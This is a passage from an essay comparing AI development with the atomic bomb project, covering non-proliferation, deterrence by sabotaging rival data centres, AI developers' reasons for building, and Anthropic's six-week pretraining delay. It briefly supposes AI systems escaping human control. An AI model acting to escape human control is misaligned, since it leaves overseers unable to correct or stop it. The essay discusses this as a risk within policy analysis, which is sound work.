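If the computing requirement falls tenfold a year, the rate Patel estimates for cost, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power is a year behind, and one with a quarter is about seven months behind. If the requirement falls only threefold a year, the first rival is about two years behind and the second about fifteen months. These figures apply if both sides know the same methods. A rival that copied a finished model would catch up sooner, and one that lacked good researchers would take longer.

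In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the leading ones by a few months at most. They consider chip controls a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, but they worry about what governments would do next. To keep dangerous abilities out of public hands for longer, governments would have to restrict models with downloadable weights, then paid access to the best models, and perhaps research papers or the movement of researchers.

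Some critics of AI non-proliferation call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. Nuclear non-proliferation needed decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but it was at least partly enforceable because uranium was a real bottleneck. They think controls on AI would take as much effort and work less well, and that governments would have to build a new system for each powerful digital technology that came later. They cite encryption software as a precedent. The US government tried to restrict it in the 1990s but later had to relax the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

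Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the money on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own security flaws, and firms that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders. These defenses would help regardless of who the attacker was or where the model came from. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and that the US government is bad at this. Resilience also helps less against weapons such as a new pandemic agent, where even one failure would be disastrous.

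A few months of delay and a resilience programme work better together. The delay gives hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems, but if they don't use it, the delay only postpones the attack.

Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, raises a different objection. He suggests that the world might be more stable if China had somewhat stronger AI, because the only country ever to use atomic bombs did so when nobody else had them. That is limited evidence for his view, since the United States dropped those bombs to end a war already under way and used no others during its four remaining years of monopoly. Nuclear parity also became stable only once each side could hit back after a surprise attack, and nobody has shown what the equivalent would be for AI.

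### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a great power to fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence on its own. According to Delaney's summary of their argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that power would use force to stop the rival, with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on the computers and power supplies. Because each side would know this, neither would race to build superintelligence.

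The idea works differently from the nuclear deterrence it is named after. During the Cold War both sides already had nuclear weapons, and each threatened to retaliate if the other used them. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a threat to attack before the other side has the weapon, which has more in common with the strikes on Iran than with the stand-off between Washington and Moscow. AI is also easy to copy. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the developer may keep the model's weights and the research methods elsewhere.

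The main objection is that a government can't attack in time unless it knows how close its rival is, and it has no equivalent of the 1949 filters. Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects are near the threshold, and an intelligence agency judges each project correctly 80 per cent of the time. It will correctly flag 4 of the 5 projects near the threshold, but it will also wrongly flag 19 of the other 95. If a government attacked every flagged project, 19 of its 23 attacks would be mistakes, and any of them could start a war. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

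Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that spies and hackers can learn a good deal about AI companies, that huge data centres are hard to hide, and that a government could begin with quiet sabotage, well short of a missile strike. A mistake would do less harm if the sabotage were quiet, but quiet sabotage would also deter less, because a company might blame its own software for a failed training run.

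Klyman and Piliero suggest an easier way to reduce such mistakes. The American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, and governments could similarly report AI accidents and the start of very large training runs. They also favour the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a model, which holds each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

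A government can keep such a promise only if it knows what its companies are doing and has the legal power to stop them. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) therefore argues that governing AI at home is more urgent and harder than designing international frameworks. In 1946 the American delegates at the United Nations could make commitments about every atomic plant in their country because the government owned them all. An American delegate negotiating over AI today would first have to find out what half a dozen companies were building.

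## Why people built what they thought dangerous

Some of the people running AI companies think the technology could kill everyone. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that Elon Musk predicts "an age of amazing abundance" but also sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots will murder humanity. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb also feared what they were making. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita looks for their reasons for building it in Richard Rhodes's 1986 history, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

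Rhodes's book already had a following among AI researchers. The computer scientist Boaz Barak compared its story with AI in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), after hearing the book praised. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Rhodes's book as popular reading in recent years, especially after Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that there would be a government AI project. The post instead recommends Rhodes's later book on the hydrogen bomb, because it covers two rival powers scaling up an existing technology.

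Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, people will very probably build it, partly for the reasons that moved the physicists. One reason he finds is disbelief. The chemist Frederick Soddy said in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he didn't expect it to happen. Tallarita admits that he has worried about AI since 2015 without meaningfully changing his life.

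Rhodes tells the story of a project that succeeded, so most of his main characters are builders. Lise Meitner, who helped explain fission, refused to work on the bomb, and the German and Japanese programmes never came close to making one. The builders' reasons therefore can't show how likely people are to build a dangerous technology. AI developers repeat those reasons, but that doesn't make them good reasons.

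### A rival will do it first

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had fled the Nazis and were working in Birmingham, explained to the British government how a uranium bomb could work. They thought it would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they also wrote that it was "quite conceivable that Germany is, in fact, developing this weapon", and that the best defence would be a threat to reply with the same weapon.

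That was a good argument in 1940. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, the German army had started uranium research, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, was working on it. A British bomb could also have deterred Germany from using its own.

The argument that Germany might build a bomb first became weaker as the war went on. Germany never gave the work priority, because its leaders expected a short war and thought a bomb would come too late, as Navarro (2025) explains in *Physicists at war*. In 1942 the German army gave up control of the research. But scientists at Los Alamos believed the Germans were two or three years ahead. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and found no sign of a serious bomb project. By the end of the year, Navarro writes, the United States was certain that Germany had given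 up. General Groves shared the news only with the group directors.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the Trinity test. The United States used its bombs on Japan, which had no bomb project that could have threatened it. *The responsibility of scientists* (Rovelli, 2026) says the project rested on an inaccurate claim about Germany. That is true, but the people who started the project could not have known the claim was wrong. The worse mistake came later, when Groves received evidence against the claim and kept it secret instead of reconsidering.

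Dario Amodei gives the same reason for building AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026). He has better evidence that a rival exists than Frisch and Peierls had, because Chinese companies release their models and anyone can test them. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

But a country's own AI may not protect it as a bomb could. The threat of retaliation might deter a government but would not deter an AI system that had escaped human control. Amodei answers that well-built AI will be among the best defences against badly built AI. That may be true of cyberattacks, but it does not help if the well-built system itself fails.

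Nobody knows whether China would agree to slow down. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should find out by pausing AI research and then trying hard to negotiate. It would resume research only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it safely could. Amodei supports talks with China but rejects a pause. Having a rival is a good reason not to fall far behind, but it does not show that the rival would refuse a deal.

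### It is inevitable

James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable". He began taking sleeping pills and was still taking them 28 years later. In January 2026 Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Geoffrey Hinton, who was less comfortable with the idea, told the *New York Times* after leaving Google in 2023 that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

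Chadwick was right that other countries would think of the bomb, but building one was much harder. Only the United States built one during the war. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, helped by stolen American designs and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Without an American project, the first bomb would probably have come years later.

If an AI company's closest competitor is three months behind, its withdrawal might delay the next advance by about three months. Several governments acting together could delay it for much longer. A group of countries may therefore still have a choice about something that seems inevitable to a single company. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects more broadly to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep people safe.

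Inevitability is also a poor reason to help build a dangerous technology. If the technology will arrive whatever one person does, that person's work isn't needed to bring it about. Helping makes sense only if it changes when the technology arrives, who controls it or how safe it is.

### Careful people should lead

On the day of the Nagasaki bombing, President Truman said of the atomic bomb, "We thank God that it has come to us, instead of to our enemies." Amodei makes a similar case for Anthropic, although he compares it with other American companies as well as foreign governments. He believes that by building AI carefully, Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

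He calls his mechanism a "race to the top". When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

A commenter called RogerDearnaley offers some illustrative numbers under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on LessWrong. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first, and 60 per cent if another company does. The risk is then 20 per cent with Anthropic in front and 40 per cent otherwise. If Anthropic has a 30 per cent chance of being first, the overall risk is

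0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%.

If Anthropic withdrew and someone else was certain to succeed, the risk would be 40 per cent. On these assumptions, Anthropic's participation lowers the risk by only six percentage points. That benefit disappears if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises both companies' risks by more than about 18 per cent of their original size. If Anthropic's example makes its rivals safer, the benefit grows.

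Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection without the arithmetic, arguing that Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own standards are woefully inadequate. Nobody has measured which effect on rivals is larger, so Amodei's claim that his company lowers the overall risk is a judgement.

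The history of the bomb also shows that careful builders may not control what they build. Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined to stop Hitler, but they had little say over how the government used their work. Anthropic owns its models and has more control. But it has already fought the Pentagon over how the military may use them, and it has had public shareholders since November.

### It may prevent something worse

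In June 1945 a panel of four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government on using the bomb. The panel reported that some of their colleagues wanted only a technical demonstration, while others thought that military use would save American lives and that the shock would help prevent future wars. The panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

No world war has followed, and Tallarita thinks the bomb has plausibly reduced the risk of one. That can't be tested, and there have been several near-disasters. The argument that the bomb would reduce the risk of war also came late. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one, but by June 1945 Germany had no bomb.

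AI developers can point to far greater peaceful benefits. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

If Amodei is right about AI's benefits, delaying it would mean many preventable deaths, but these have to be weighed against the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, so that a year's delay means 20 million more deaths. Counting only the little over 8 billion people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The benefits are therefore a strong reason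 to build AI eventually, but a weak reason to build it as fast as possible.

### The problem is attractive

Oppenheimer told his former colleagues at Los Alamos in November 1945, "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." In 1954 he said at a government hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it first and argue about its use afterwards, and that they had done so with the atomic bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, called the physics of nuclear explosions "the theorist's paradise", though he also believed the work was indispensable to his country.

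In 2015, Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued with AI research despite his fears. Hinton echoed Oppenheimer, saying he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

This is an honest explanation, but it can't justify exposing other people to danger. It also casts some doubt on the other reasons, because people who enjoy a problem are likely to be too easily convinced that they have a duty to solve it. The scientists at Los Alamos worked as hard after Germany's surrender as before it. Some of them feared a long war with Japan, but many also wanted to know whether the device would work.

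### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard tried to slow the German programme before it began. In early 1939 he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their measurements of the neutrons released by fission, because these would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring, and within days German scientists were writing to their government about uranium.

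Szilard had more success in 1940, when American journals began to withhold sensitive papers. One unpublished result showed that pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to use in a reactor. A German team that tested less pure graphite got a discouraging result, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

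AI safety researchers have studied Szilard as a possible model. Katja Grace examined his record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published her conclusions in *New report* (2015). She found that his secret patent on the chain reaction achieved little, but that his other efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project somewhat. The delay may have made little difference, because the German project was far behind for other reasons. Szilard also helped write Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, who then set up a committee, but Grace doubted that the committee was the reason the American programme later sped up.

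Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret needed every important laboratory to cooperate, and one refusal was enough to spoil it. AI companies now keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, but this does little to slow the industry when several of them can make the same discovery independently.

### The scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one, he decided to leave. Groves let him go on condition that he kept the reason secret and told colleagues he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. His departure therefore had no visible effect on the project. He later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

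Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder. Five days later, Oppenheimer's panel rejected a demonstration.

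In July a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago found that only 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Szilard then wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused public, detailed surrender terms. Seventy people in Chicago signed it, but Edward Teller declined to circulate it at Los Alamos. Groves's office held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

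These efforts came after the United States had built the factories and nearly finished the bombs. The objectors also had to send their arguments through the officials they disagreed with and could not appeal to the public. Scientists were more successful once the secret was out. Their lobbying in 1945 and 1946 helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and Congress created a civilian commission instead.

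AI researchers can object in public from the start. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned because he thought AI could cause human extinction. He had left OpenAI earlier that year, hoping Anthropic would be more careful. He now wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Philbrick (2026) in Slate's newsletter. Public attention to AI risk then surged, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown within days. Amodei gives other reasons for his call, including faster progress and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so Coxon's resignation may not have prompted it.

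### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. No incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

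Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and its researchers can use what they learn in the meantime.

They expect more from another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. They estimate that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which they estimate would delay the first milestone by about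 two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have been using its chips for later stages of training anyway. RogerDearnaley pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Outsiders can't settle this from an announcement, but the independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to.

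The delay may still improve safety more than the estimate suggests, because better security could stop a thief from copying the finished model, whenever it arrives. But the delay does very little to slow AI development. It also differs from Rotblat's choice, because Amodei has postponed one stage of the work and has no plan to stop.

### The statement against Anthropic

Twelve days before that announcement, the Center for AI Safety had organised a public attack on Anthropic's reasons for building. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast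 as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

People can warn about a technology while building it without being hypocritical. Frisch and Peierls did both, and in 1940 they had good reason to. The charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic is fair only if its participation makes the danger worse, and Amodei and his critics disagree about whether it does. The breadth of the coalition does not settle that question, because its members disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some have worked for or founded companies that compete with Anthropic.

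The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is easier to check. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Amodei still says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise depends on the company's own future judgement.

A financial stake makes such a judgement harder to trust. The physicists were trying to win a war and earned ordinary salaries, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so its leaders and many of its staff would lose a great deal of money if they concluded they should stop. Adam Tooze's point about investors applies to individual companies as well as to the economy. Profit doesn't make Amodei's reasons false, but it is a good reason to let people without shares in the company help decide whether those reasons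 still hold.

The physicists faced pressures that AI developers do not. Their countries were at war, and they could not discuss their doubts publicly or find out what Germany was doing. Amodei can publish his reasons, and his critics can answer them within a day. He can also measure how close his rivals are. This makes it easier to notice when a reason for building no longer holds, but competition may still keep a company from stopping. In 1944 Groves could have told his scientists that the German threat was gone, and the government could have stopped the project without losing a race. If Anthropic stopped today, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would probably continue, and only governments could make all of them stop.
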